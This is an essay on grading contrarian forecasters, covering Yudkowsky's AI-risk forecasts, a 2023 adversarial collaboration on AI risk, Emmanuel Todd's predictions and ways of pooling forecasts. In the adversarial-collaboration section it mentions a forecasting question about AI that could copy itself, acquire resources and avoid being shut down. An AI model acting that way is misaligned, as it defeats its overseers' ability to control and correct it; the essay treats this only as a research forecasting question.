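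A contrarian's needless disagreements, like a forecaster's false alarms, can be more revealing than the successes, so it is useful to ask contrarians questions on which the majority is right. Yudkowsky was sure that nobody had rigged the World Trade Center with explosives, but he doubted that asking about it would help much. Suppose that 20 out of 100 contrarians are careful, and reject the majority view 80% of the time when it is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. The other 80 reject it 80% of the time in either case. A question on which the majority is wrong can't separate the groups, because 80% of each will get it right. But if the people who got it right then answer a question on which the majority is right, careful contrarians will make up 53% of those who get both right, up from 20%.

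Tetlock's finding that forecasting skill carries over to other fields gives the fourth step some support, but he measured that skill on many scored questions. Yudkowsky admitted that his three questions had more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition. Someone who recognizes bad arguments about consciousness may have no special talent for forecasting recessions, so Yudkowsky's idea of sorting economists by their opinion of many-worlds seems unpromising. He did not rely much on such methods himself and preferred to examine the arguments.

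### Judging thinkers by their best ideas

The biologist Lynn Margulis might have done well on a test like Yudkowsky's. She championed the theory that mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria. Most biologists resisted the theory at first, but she was right. She also doubted that HIV causes AIDS and believed a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001.

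In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) says he thinks someone who notices patterns that everyone else has missed will probably also see patterns that aren't there. His examples include Isaac Newton, who looked for codes in the Bible, and the chemist Linus Pauling, who thought vitamin C cured everything. Alexander recommends judging such people by their best ideas and forgiving the worst.

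He asks us to imagine a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half of the hypotheses are false, and half are true and as important as relativity. He thinks the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and that it would still be very valuable if only one hypothesis in a thousand were true. Suppose a laboratory can test each hypothesis for $100,000, and one in a thousand leads to a cure for a disease. Testing would then cost about $100 million per cure, less than drug companies usually spend developing one new medicine.

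This works because a false hypothesis wastes only the effort of testing it. Reading takes little effort too, so a defence ministry loses little by considering Jiang's views. But suppose the box produced warnings that a dam was about to burst, and again one in a thousand was true. If engineers could not inspect the dam in time, a city that acted on every warning would evacuate a thousand times for each flood.

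Alexander accepts several limits to his rule. If someone has had 99 stupid ideas, the hundredth is more likely to have a flaw we haven't noticed, even if it looks good. He also says that beginners should read a textbook, and that people who don't trust themselves to spot errors should read someone who reliably gives the conventional view.

One reader replied that she had followed the same rule for years and regretted it. She had encouraged people to listen to a man who had some good ideas, without warning them about his faults. She now thought communities need to know whose claims they can build on, and that a group can spot manipulation more easily than one listener. Alexander mostly agreed. He said he had been thinking of books, and that charisma has more power in person. He wished he had added more warnings, but doubted they would do much good, because gullible people don't know they are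 gullible.

### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that people could at best hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought that many people were taking this estimate on trust. His own estimate of the risk this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had thought about the subject for a long time. The table gives Garfinkel's main examples and commenters' replies to them.

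| What Yudkowsky believed | Garfinkel's criticism | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first | It did not arrive | He was about 20, and later disowned his early work |
| 2001: his small team would build superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not | He called the date a guess |
| 2008: a small team with little computing power could build an AI that would improve itself and quickly transform the economy | Progress has needed enormous computing power and amounts of data | Simple, general programs have solved many kinds of problem, as he expected |
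| Early 2010s: the chance of disaster from AI was about 50% | The arguments had large gaps and assumed a very sudden leap | They were strong enough, and a leap lasting a few years would also be dangerous |
| 2016: theorems about consistent choices help show why advanced AI would be dangerous | The theorems imply little about how real AI systems will behave | He had a better argument in mind than the one his critics attacked |

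The first two forecasts clearly failed. Yudkowsky made them about two years apart, when he was very young, so they are closer to one mistake than to two. But Garfinkel had a good reason to include the first, because in 1999 Yudkowsky was also giving a high probability to extinction from a new technology, after thinking about it a great deal and when few others agreed.

Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast, from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, is the most informative. Hanson had stressed computing power and data more. Christiano thought events had since looked more like Hanson's picture of gradual progress spread across many organizations, but that Hanson's dates for advanced AI looked bad. Given what companies now spend on AI, Yudkowsky's scenario of a small team with little computing power looks even less realistic than it did in 2022. However, AI has begun to speed up AI research, which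 was central to his forecast. Like many of the outliers discussed earlier, he was more accurate about what would happen than about how.

Another commenter pointed to a success in the early material. In 1999 Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for superhuman AI, when almost everyone else would have given it practically no chance of arriving that decade. If it arrives in the next few years, he will have been much closer than they were. But two years later he preferred 2008 or 2010, and anyone who credits him for the first prediction has to count the second too.

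Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the website where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, answered that Yudkowsky had often disowned his early opinions. Garfinkel replied that he could find nothing on what Yudkowsky had learned from the nanotechnology forecast about forecasting AI. A disowned forecast still counts in Yudkowsky's record, but if he learned from it, that is a reason to expect better forecasts from him later.

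Garfinkel said from the start that he had deliberately picked examples that reflected badly on Yudkowsky, and that a full review would be more favourable. After reading the comments, he added that he had not properly defended his main claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had used the first cases that came to mind. He said he might drop the example about theorems, but he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

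That conclusion seems reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. A list of someone's worst forecasts is a selected sample, just like a list of outliers who turned out to be right. It can refute the claim that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record, but it can't show how often he is wrong.

### Originality and reliable probabilities

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Garfinkel was using the wrong standard, because opening up a new subject is very different from predicting the weather, and in a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that many other researchers have cleaner records only because they have never made a large claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and would correct for it, but he would still defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. He thinks deference mainly helps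 people choose which ideas to take seriously.

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but answered that this didn't mean his probabilities deserved unusual weight. Most people in the field already took the danger seriously, and they needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

Another commenter observed that many experts had since moved towards Yudkowsky's position. Garfinkel replied by imagining a forecaster who says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and other people raise their estimates, though to well below 50%. Their move towards the forecaster's view doesn't show that 50% was ever reasonable. The first person to take a danger seriously may have thought about it longest, but may also have been first because they were too confident.

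Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, explained why the exact probability matters to funders. Suppose a foundation is choosing between preventing extinction from AI and from pandemics. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone anyway, pandemic work keeps half its value. If the chance is 99.99%, it keeps one part in 10,000. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and others guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%. Even at 95%, pandemic work would be worth only a tenth of what it is worth at 50%.

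Ngo thought this was the wrong way to use an outlier's views. He would not put one person's probability into a calculation. He would ask what each well-developed view of the world recommends, and then give each a share of the money or time. In one of his examples, Yudkowsky gives his central claims a 90% chance of being true and Ngo gives them 10%. Ngo halves the 90% to correct for overconfidence and gives the result a weight of 30%:

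0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

So even a lot of deference only doubles the value of supporting Yudkowsky's work. Ngo thought this was a small change, given how uncertain such decisions are. Shah disagreed, because doubling a project's share of a budget from 10% to 20% makes a big difference to the project and leaves less for everything else.

Ngo also argued that someone can make good forecasts without knowing which policies work. Suppose Kurzweil foresaw that computing power would drive AI progress but believed that nobody could change the future. His forecasts would be valuable, but he would have no idea what to recommend. Ngo would therefore prefer to judge people by how well their past advice would have turned out. Shah agreed in principle but thought this was much harder to find out than whether their forecasts came true.

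Ngo makes a good case for reading Yudkowsky, but Garfinkel is right that this doesn't justify adopting Yudkowsky's numbers. The toy company could correct the excitable forecaster because it knew exactly how much that person exaggerated. Nobody knows this about Yudkowsky. Ngo halved the 90% only for the sake of argument, and a different correction could easily lead to a different decision.

### From one person to a whole community

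Matthews applied the same reasoning to a group. In 2015, as a journalist, he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He had expected to hear mostly about global poverty and animal welfare, and worried that speculation about AI was distracting a valuable movement. Several people he met there later did influential work on AI, including a co-founder of Anthropic. He now says he has "much, much more" trust in the people who were predicting more than ten years ago that AI would be transformative, and less in mainstream institutions, because they were unprepared.

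He does not accept all of their conclusions. He is extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, though in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. He doesn't expect AI to be running robot factories in the desert any time soon, but he will listen to someone who makes the case. He now works for a foundation that funds many people in this community, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

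Whether one success should raise trust in a whole group depends on what its members share.

If these thinkers foresaw the importance of AI by extending trends and taking strange conclusions seriously, their success is some evidence for other forecasts they make in the same way. But the method has also produced false alarms. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts active in the 1990s, as a case where such speculation went badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were debating AI on the Extropians' mailing list in 1998. The community's record therefore depends on when we think it began, and dating it from the 2010s leaves out some of its early failures, including Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast.

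Or they may share information. Employees of AI companies see new models before the public does, and their friends hear rumours. That is a good reason to trust them about what AI will do next year, a much weaker reason to trust them about economic growth, and no reason to trust them about diet or politics.

If the members of a group share only their membership, we learn very little about the rest from one member's success. People who already think AI is important are more likely to join, and members read the same essays. If a hundred people believe something because they all read one persuasive essay, and they turn out to be right, that is closer to one success than to a hundred. Matthews also remembers the people from the conference who became prominent, and we don't know how the others did.

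Matthews is justified in listening to the community he once dismissed, since this treats its members as a source of ideas. He also has reason to trust two members he names, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, about the near future of AI. Their published forecasts for 2025 were very accurate, although they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Their scores are little evidence about other members who have never published a forecast.

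### Deferring to the experts instead

It may be simpler to ignore individual thinkers and follow expert opinion. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, defended a strong version of this policy in his 2017 essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*. He argued that on most questions we should give hardly any weight to the view we personally find most persuasive, and should adopt something close to an idealized consensus of experts. If two equally able and informed people disagree, neither has a good reason to prefer a view just because it is their own. If experts know more than we do, we have even less reason to prefer our own view.

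Lewis distinguished between what seems true to someone who examines the arguments and what that person should believe after taking other people's opinions into account. He didn't want everyone to think alike. A biologist can spend years on a theory she finds convincing while accepting that most of her colleagues reject it and that she should bet accordingly.

*Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a blog post, gives some informal support for this policy. Its writer had been drawn to contrarian claims that sleep is overrated, that medicine does little for health, that education has few benefits and that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Each claim seemed wrong once the writer looked into it further. Such claims spread partly because people enjoy reading attacks on accepted views, while hardly anyone reads a dull review of the evidence for those views. But one commenter noted that a correct contrarian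 claim stops being contrarian once it has persuaded people, as happened with criticism of small psychology studies. A survey of claims that are still contrarian will therefore leave out many that were correct. Other commenters thought the writer had been too quick to reject some of the claims, including the one about medicine.

Yudkowsky attacked epistemic modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that experts can keep making a mistake when nobody in their profession gains by correcting it, so we should look at their incentives before we defer to them. One of his examples was the Bank of Japan, which he believed had badly hurt the Japanese economy by creating too little money for years. But he had taken this view from economists who criticized the bank, so his example is partly a case of choosing the right experts.

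That choice is especially hard for new dangers. Many computer scientists had given little thought to whether advanced AI would be dangerous, while most people who studied the question full time did so because they were already worried. Neither group is an obvious source of neutral experts. Matthews's mistake in 2015 came partly from assuming that mainstream scientists would have spoken up if the danger were real.

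Deference can also distort the consensus. Suppose five researchers privately put the chance of a disaster at 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, an average of 20%. The most worried one speaks first. Each of the others then states a figure halfway between their own estimate and the average of the figures already given: 35%, 29%, 26% and 24%. The average of all five public figures is about 35%, so anyone who defers to the panel gives the first speaker's opinion far too much weight. Applying Lewis's distinction, the panel could avoid this by collecting private estimates before the discussion and averaging those.

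## How to score forecasts and explanations separately

Anyone who doesn't want to defer to a contrarian can check the contrarian's record. That record usually consists of books, interviews and lectures that mix forecasts, explanations and advice, so a grader has to separate these before scoring them.

### The procedure

1. Collect every dated claim the person has made about the future, including the ones he or she later withdrew. A grader who starts from the famous hit will overlook the false alarms.
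2. Sort the claims into outcomes, timing, causes and remedies. One sentence may contain all four.
3. Turn each outcome into a question with a deadline, before looking up what happened.
4. For each stated cause, write down something that should be true if the cause is right and that supporters of a rival explanation would deny.
5. Work out what a plain trend line or base rate would have predicted without any story.
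6. Look up the answers and score each layer on its own.

It helps to ask the same outcome question with several deadlines. If the accountant said in January that the savings bank would fail within the year, and it failed four years later, she gets no credit on the one-year question. She gets some on a five-year question, where she was closer than people who thought the bank was safe. A forecaster who predicted the failure of a bank that never fails gets no credit on either.

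If the forecaster gave probabilities, the outcomes get a Brier score. To find out whether the story added anything to the trend line, compare their scores:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ trend line's Brier score).

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the forecaster only matched the trend line. Brier's weather forecaster scored about 0.10, against 0.21 for the base rate, which gives a skill of about 0.5. The typical individual in the 2022 tournament on extreme risks would have had a skill of 0 or less, because they did not beat the trend.

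The grader scores a cause by its likelihood ratio against rival explanations, and a remedy by comparing people who followed the advice with people who did nothing. These two scores should be kept separate from each other and from the forecast score. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) argues that the forecasting records of international relations scholars reveal little about whether their theories are true, but a good deal about how far to trust their claims about what a policy would achieve.

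*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) presents a method of debate that separates a forecast from its evidence. In its example, someone proposes a 75% chance that the Tokyo Olympics will not take place in 2020 as planned, and cites a poll showing that most Japanese people want to cancel them. The other participants argue about whether 75% is too high or too low. Even if they dismiss the poll, they still have to decide what the probability should be.

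### Small questions that bear on a large one

"The West is in decline" has no deadline, and people could argue indefinitely about whether it came true. A good question passes the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) gives the example of replacing "Will I fall in love?" with "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?"

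The replacement loses something, since people can fall in love without marrying Jane Smith. Philip Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of small questions that each bear on the large one. Someone worried about another Korean war could ask whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon this year, fire a missile over Japan or shell a South Korean island. No single answer would settle the matter, but several together would show whether things were moving towards war. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Scoblic and Tetlock recommend combining the probabilities from such questions with scenarios, detailed stories about how the future might go. Their reason, quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), is that scenarios are often too sweeping to be useful, while single forecasts are too narrow.

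Some small questions are far more useful than others. Suppose a saver thinks a savings bank has a 10% chance of failing and can follow one of two questions.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Chance of failure after "yes" | Chance of failure after "no" | Average change in the saver's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bank cancel its dividend by June? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| Will the police arrest its manager by June? | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 1.6 points |

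An arrest would be much more alarming, but it is so unlikely that the saver can expect to learn little by waiting for one. Researchers call the expected change in belief the "value of information". They usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea to look for good questions about AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 specialists and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change that probability a lot. They could then ask what would matter next if such an event occurred, building a tree of possibilities. The researchers wrote 75 questions based on the answers, and eight superforecasters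 estimated how much each would change their forecasts.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But there were only eight raters, and even the best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments failing to respond effectively, was only about 6% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best of the popular questions was 0.3% as informative.

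### Asking both sides what would change their minds

A critic who writes the questions alone may choose ones on which the contrarian looks bad. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides instead agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI worked for eight weeks with eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, argued online and met in pairs to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

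| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

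An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The groups' estimates hardly converged, and some people who changed theirs credited the news, such as governments' growing interest in regulation, more than the discussion. Each side could summarize the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The worried participants gave it a 25% chance and would have been somewhat reassured if it didn't happen. But learning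 the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Some popular topics did not explain the disagreement about catastrophe. The median person on each side would not have changed their estimate on learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% a year until 2030. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried participants gave 10%. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, but the sceptics had expected this to raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 0.12%, and the worried participants had expected it to lower theirs slightly. A forecaster who was right about the mathematics has earned credit for that question, but almost none for their view about catastrophe.

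These figures come from 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and most of the estimates took them about ten minutes each. People may also react to a real event more strongly than they expect. But the study gives reason to doubt that a few years of correct short-range forecasts will show who is right about the long run. The groups disagreed about matters that no question for 2030 could settle, such as how quickly the world usually changes and whether to trust a long chain of theoretical argument.

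Still, agreeing on the questions makes the answers harder to explain away. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) propose that rival schools of thought bet their reputations on such questions and keep scorecards of who honours the bets. Few participants would change sides. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One wrote that the studies had shown under which conditions each side's intuition was correct, which is often the most useful result for a grader.

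### Comparing competing explanations

Intelligence analysts have their own method for the fourth step, called "analysis of competing hypotheses". Richards Heuer, who spent most of his career at the CIA, developed it to stop analysts from collecting evidence for the explanation they already favoured. Analysts list all the reasonable explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. For the savings bank, part of the table might look like this.

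| Evidence | The managers are stealing | The drought ruined the borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| The bank closed | Fits | Fits |
| Most farmers had stopped repaying their loans | Neither fits nor conflicts | Fits |
| The managers kept their own savings in the bank | Conflicts | Fits |

Analysts work across the rows and set aside evidence that fits every explanation, such as the closure. They then prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. This roughly approximates comparing likelihood ratios. It also guards against the common mistake of choosing the explanation with the most evidence in its favour, since a contrarian can always produce a long list of facts that fit. But counting conflicts doesn't account for how strong each one is or how probable the explanations were to begin with.

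The evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses works is weak. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced people's bias towards their first opinion, but only among people who were not experienced analysts. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who used whatever approach they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its final probabilities. Many analysts in both groups gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Adjusting the probabilities to total 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%.

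The table is useful for the questions it raises. Someone who fills in the third row may realize that nobody has checked where the managers kept their savings. The final probabilities should be calculated correctly from separate estimates by several people.

### What written reasons reveal about accuracy

A contrarian with few settled forecasts has usually still written a lot, and several researchers have tried to measure forecasting skill from writing alone. Zong, Ritter and Hovy's *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) studied 55,099 written justifications by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. It ranked the forecasters by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the top 500 with the bottom 500.

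The better forecasters wrote more, about 69 words and punctuation marks per answer against 47 for the worse ones. They used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, wrote more about the past and less about the present and future, and used less emotional language. They also expressed uncertainty more often. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were more typical of good forecasters, and "there will be" of poor ones. A computer model that saw only the text could tell which group a forecaster came from about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the comparison included people nearer the middle of the ranking.

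Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to score forecasters' rationales for two habits of thought in two sets of tournament data. The first was comparison with similar past cases. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in the summer of 2019, one forecaster noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, while another wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. The second habit, which the researchers call dialectical complexity, was weighing opposing arguments instead of giving reasons for only one side.

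| Correlation with accuracy | 485 paid online workers, 2019 | Good Judgment Project, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with past cases | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing opposing arguments | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

These effects are modest. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Some of the Good Judgment forecasters had also been trained to look for past cases, and that training made them more accurate in other ways, so the habit itself may explain less than the correlation suggests. Tentative words predicted accuracy in only one of the two data sets, so a grader shouldn't give a contrarian much credit for sounding humble.

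Graders also should not rely on forecasters' own accounts of how they think. In one year of the project, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered similar past cases. Ticking the box had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, while the software's rating of what they wrote had a correlation of 0.33.

It is unclear how well this applies to books and television interviews. Forecasters in tournaments have no reason to write persuasively and little time to write. *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that organizers need thirty or more questions to identify the best forecasters, so forecasters can't spend ten hours on each. The paid workers' answers averaged 73 words. A writer who learned what the software detects could add a few past cases and the word "however" without thinking any differently.

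Written reasons can also show where a forecast came from, even when they are wrong. Suppose the base rate of bank failure is 10% and two analysts each say 40%. If they both relied on the same newspaper article, the best estimate is still 40%. If they used independent evidence, each analyst's evidence multiplies the odds by six, and the two together justify an estimate of about 80%. *Tell Me Why* (2025) argues that explanations are valuable because they reveal which information forecasters share.

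### Emmanuel Todd's record

Emmanuel Todd, a French historian and demographer, has made bold forecasts for nearly fifty years. In 1976 he published *La Chute finale* (*The Final Fall*), which predicted that the Soviet system would collapse or dissolve in ten, twenty or thirty years. He distrusted Soviet economic statistics, so he looked for evidence that officials had less reason to falsify. Official figures showed infant deaths rising from 22.9 per thousand births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, an extraordinary change for an industrial country at peace, and the government then stopped publishing them. Todd concluded that the planned economy was failing and could no longer improve people's lives.

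He deserves full credit for the outcome, which few specialists expected and which could not have been predicted by extending a trend line. American intelligence estimated Soviet growth at about 5% a year in the late 1960s and 3% in the early 1970s. Extending that decline implied that the economy would stop growing soon after 1980, but many states survive stagnation. He deserves less credit for the timing. The collapse came after fifteen years, but his range covered two decades, and someone who saw only a 1% chance of collapse each year would have put the chance of collapse within a range that long at 18%.

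Todd's explanation gets partial credit. Most historians count the stagnant economy among the reasons for the Soviet collapse, but Gorbachev's decisions also mattered, and Todd could not have foreseen them. If Todd was right that people had lost patience with an economy that was falling behind, trouble should have started where they could most easily compare their lives with the West's. By Carrère d'Encausse's account, it should have started in Central Asia. The revolts came in Eastern Europe and the Baltic republics, which favours Todd's explanation over hers.

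The infant deaths are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver argued in 1986 that better recording of deaths, especially in Central Asia, might account for much of the increase. If a rising rate signals a failing state, it should also keep rising as the state fails, but the official Soviet rate fell from about 27 in 1980 to 23 in 1989. The American rate rose by about 3% in 2002 and again in 2022 without any collapse, though those increases were much smaller. Like the accountant who noticed late payments, Todd may have seen a sign of real trouble and read too much into it.

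His later forecasts were mostly about the United States and the West.

| Year | What Todd expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The United States would lose its place as the only superpower | China became a serious rival, but the forecast needs a test and a deadline |
| 2002 | A stock-market panic, then a fall in the dollar, would end American dominance | Markets panicked in 2008 and the dollar rose |
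| 2002 | Europe and Russia would draw together, away from the United States | France and Germany sided with Russia against the Iraq war in 2003, but Europe imposed heavy sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| 2012 | François Hollande would become a radical reformer as president of France | He governed as a moderate |
| 2024 | Russia would defeat the West in Ukraine | The answer depends on what counts as a defeat |

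The 2002 forecasts come from *Après l'empire* (*After the Empire*), published about six months before the Iraq war. In it, he argued that the United States depended on foreign goods and money, and fought weak countries to make itself look indispensable. The first forecast in the table looks good now, but it loses much of its credit under the trend-line test. China's economy had grown by nearly 10% a year since 1978, and anyone who extended that growth would have predicted a rival without a theory of American weakness. He made the same mistake about the dollar as Roubini and Schiff. He also welcomed a closer partnership between Europe and Russia as a remedy, but European countries that came to rely on Russian gas suffered for it in 2022.

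In *La Défaite de l'Occident* (*The Defeat of the West*, 2024), Emmanuel Todd returned to infant deaths and noted that Russia's rate had fallen below America's, at about 4.4 per thousand against 5.4. Cuba also reported a lower rate than the United States for many years, so a low rate is weak evidence of military strength. Todd attributed the West's weakness to the loss of industry and engineers and to the disappearance of Protestantism, which he thinks had sustained education and hard work.

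A rival explanation for the West's shortage of artillery shells is that Western governments stopped buying many weapons after the Cold War. If so, production should recover once governments place large orders, whereas on Todd's account it should stay low because the skills and the work ethic have gone. American output of the main type of shell roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, which favours the rival explanation, but it stayed well below the army's target of 100,000 a month, which gives Todd's a little support. Neither result is strong evidence about the role of Protestantism, because a country can lose its engineers for many other reasons.

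### Vague texts, few answers and hindsight

Todd rarely gave probabilities, so his score depends heavily on the ones a grader assigns. Four of his forecasts are clear enough to settle: the Soviet collapse, the dollar, Europe's partnership with Russia, and Hollande. If the grader treats each as a 90% forecast, his Brier score is 0.61, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. At 60% each, it is 0.31. The score also doesn't account for how surprising each event was, and the Soviet collapse was by far the most surprising. Four forecasts from nearly fifty years are too few to measure his skill, and another grader could easily have picked four others.

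Open Philanthropy looked into grading long-range predictions and found many too vague to judge. One from 1975 said that an American satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. That could mean each link or the whole system, and the forecast may be right on one reading and wrong on the other. It is better to record such a claim as ungradable than to guess. It also helps to report the share of ungradable claims, because a forecaster with two hits and sixty ungradable claims has a much weaker record than one with two hits and no other claims.

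Turning vague claims into questions is especially risky when the grader knows what happened. Before Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things that happened. A grader who knows that the Soviet Union fell may likewise find a firm prediction in a sentence that readers in 1976 took as a general complaint. The grader's interests can also affect the marking, as when Ray Kurzweil generously marked his own predictions.

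The best protection is to divide the work. One person copies out the claims, and another, who has not looked up the results, writes the questions. Two more grade the answers separately and report how often they disagreed. This is slow, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to make writing questions cheaper. A model can also search decades of interviews for dated claims much faster than a person. But knowing the outcome is a worse problem for a model than for a human grader, because its training data includes thousands of accounts of the fall of the Soviet Union and nobody can hide the result from it. The model should quote the exact sentence behind every claim so that a person can check whether the forecast is there.

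## How much weight a dissenting forecast should get

After grading a dissenter's record, a decision-maker still has to combine the dissenter's forecast with everyone else's. Suppose a finance ministry asks ten forecasters for the chance that a large bank will fail within a year. Nine say 5% and one says 60%. Common methods of combining these forecasts give answers from about 0.5% to more than 20%, and in some situations the right answer would be even higher.

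### Medians, means and log-odds

The median is the middle forecast in sorted order, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of forecasts. If nine forecasters say 5% and one says 60%, the median is 5%, and it would still be 5% if the dissenter said 100%. The mean is (9 × 5% + 60%) ÷ 10, or 10.5%.

A third method averages the logarithms of the odds. If forecaster *i* states the probability *pᵢ* and has the weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, then

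*L* = Σ *wᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)), and the combined probability is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*L*)).

A forecast of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, whose logarithm is −2.94. A forecast of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, whose logarithm is 0.41. With equal weights, *L* is 0.9 × (−2.94) + 0.1 × 0.41, or −2.61, which converts back to 6.9%.

The ministry might trust the dissenter more than the others and give that forecast 30% of the weight, leaving 70% for the other nine.

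| Method | Equal weights | 30% of the weight on the dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Average of log-odds | 6.9% | 12.6% |
| Mean | 10.5% | 21.5% |

The median stays at 5% until the dissenter has at least half of the weight.

The choice of method matters most for rare disasters. If nine people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001% and one says 10%, the mean is about 1%, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.0025%, which is about 400 times lower. Averaging log-odds also means that one person who claims certainty can determine the result. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which compares ways of combining AI models' forecasts, follows the usual convention that one forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%, unless another forecast is 100%.

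*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each formula gives the right answer. The mean is right when one of several accounts of the situation is correct and we don't know which. The weight on the dissenter is then the probability that the dissenter's account is correct. If the ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that the dissenter understands banking crises and the other nine don't, the combined forecast is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%, or 16%. The average of log-odds is right when, for example, the forecasters are all repeating the same evidence.

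When the forecasters have separate pieces of evidence, the ministry should multiply their likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule requires, instead of using either average. Tammet and colleagues simulated bettors who used different formulas. When the sources had separate evidence, a bettor who took the mean had about half as much money after ten bets as one who multiplied, and about 1/478 as much after a hundred.

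### Trimming

Trimming means discarding the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest. If the ministry drops one forecast from each end, it loses the dissenter and one of the nine, and the average is 5%.

Trimming outlying forecasts usually improves accuracy, because many outliers are mistakes. The median, which is the most extreme form of trimming, generally did better than the mean in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used tournament questions with thirty forecasts each.

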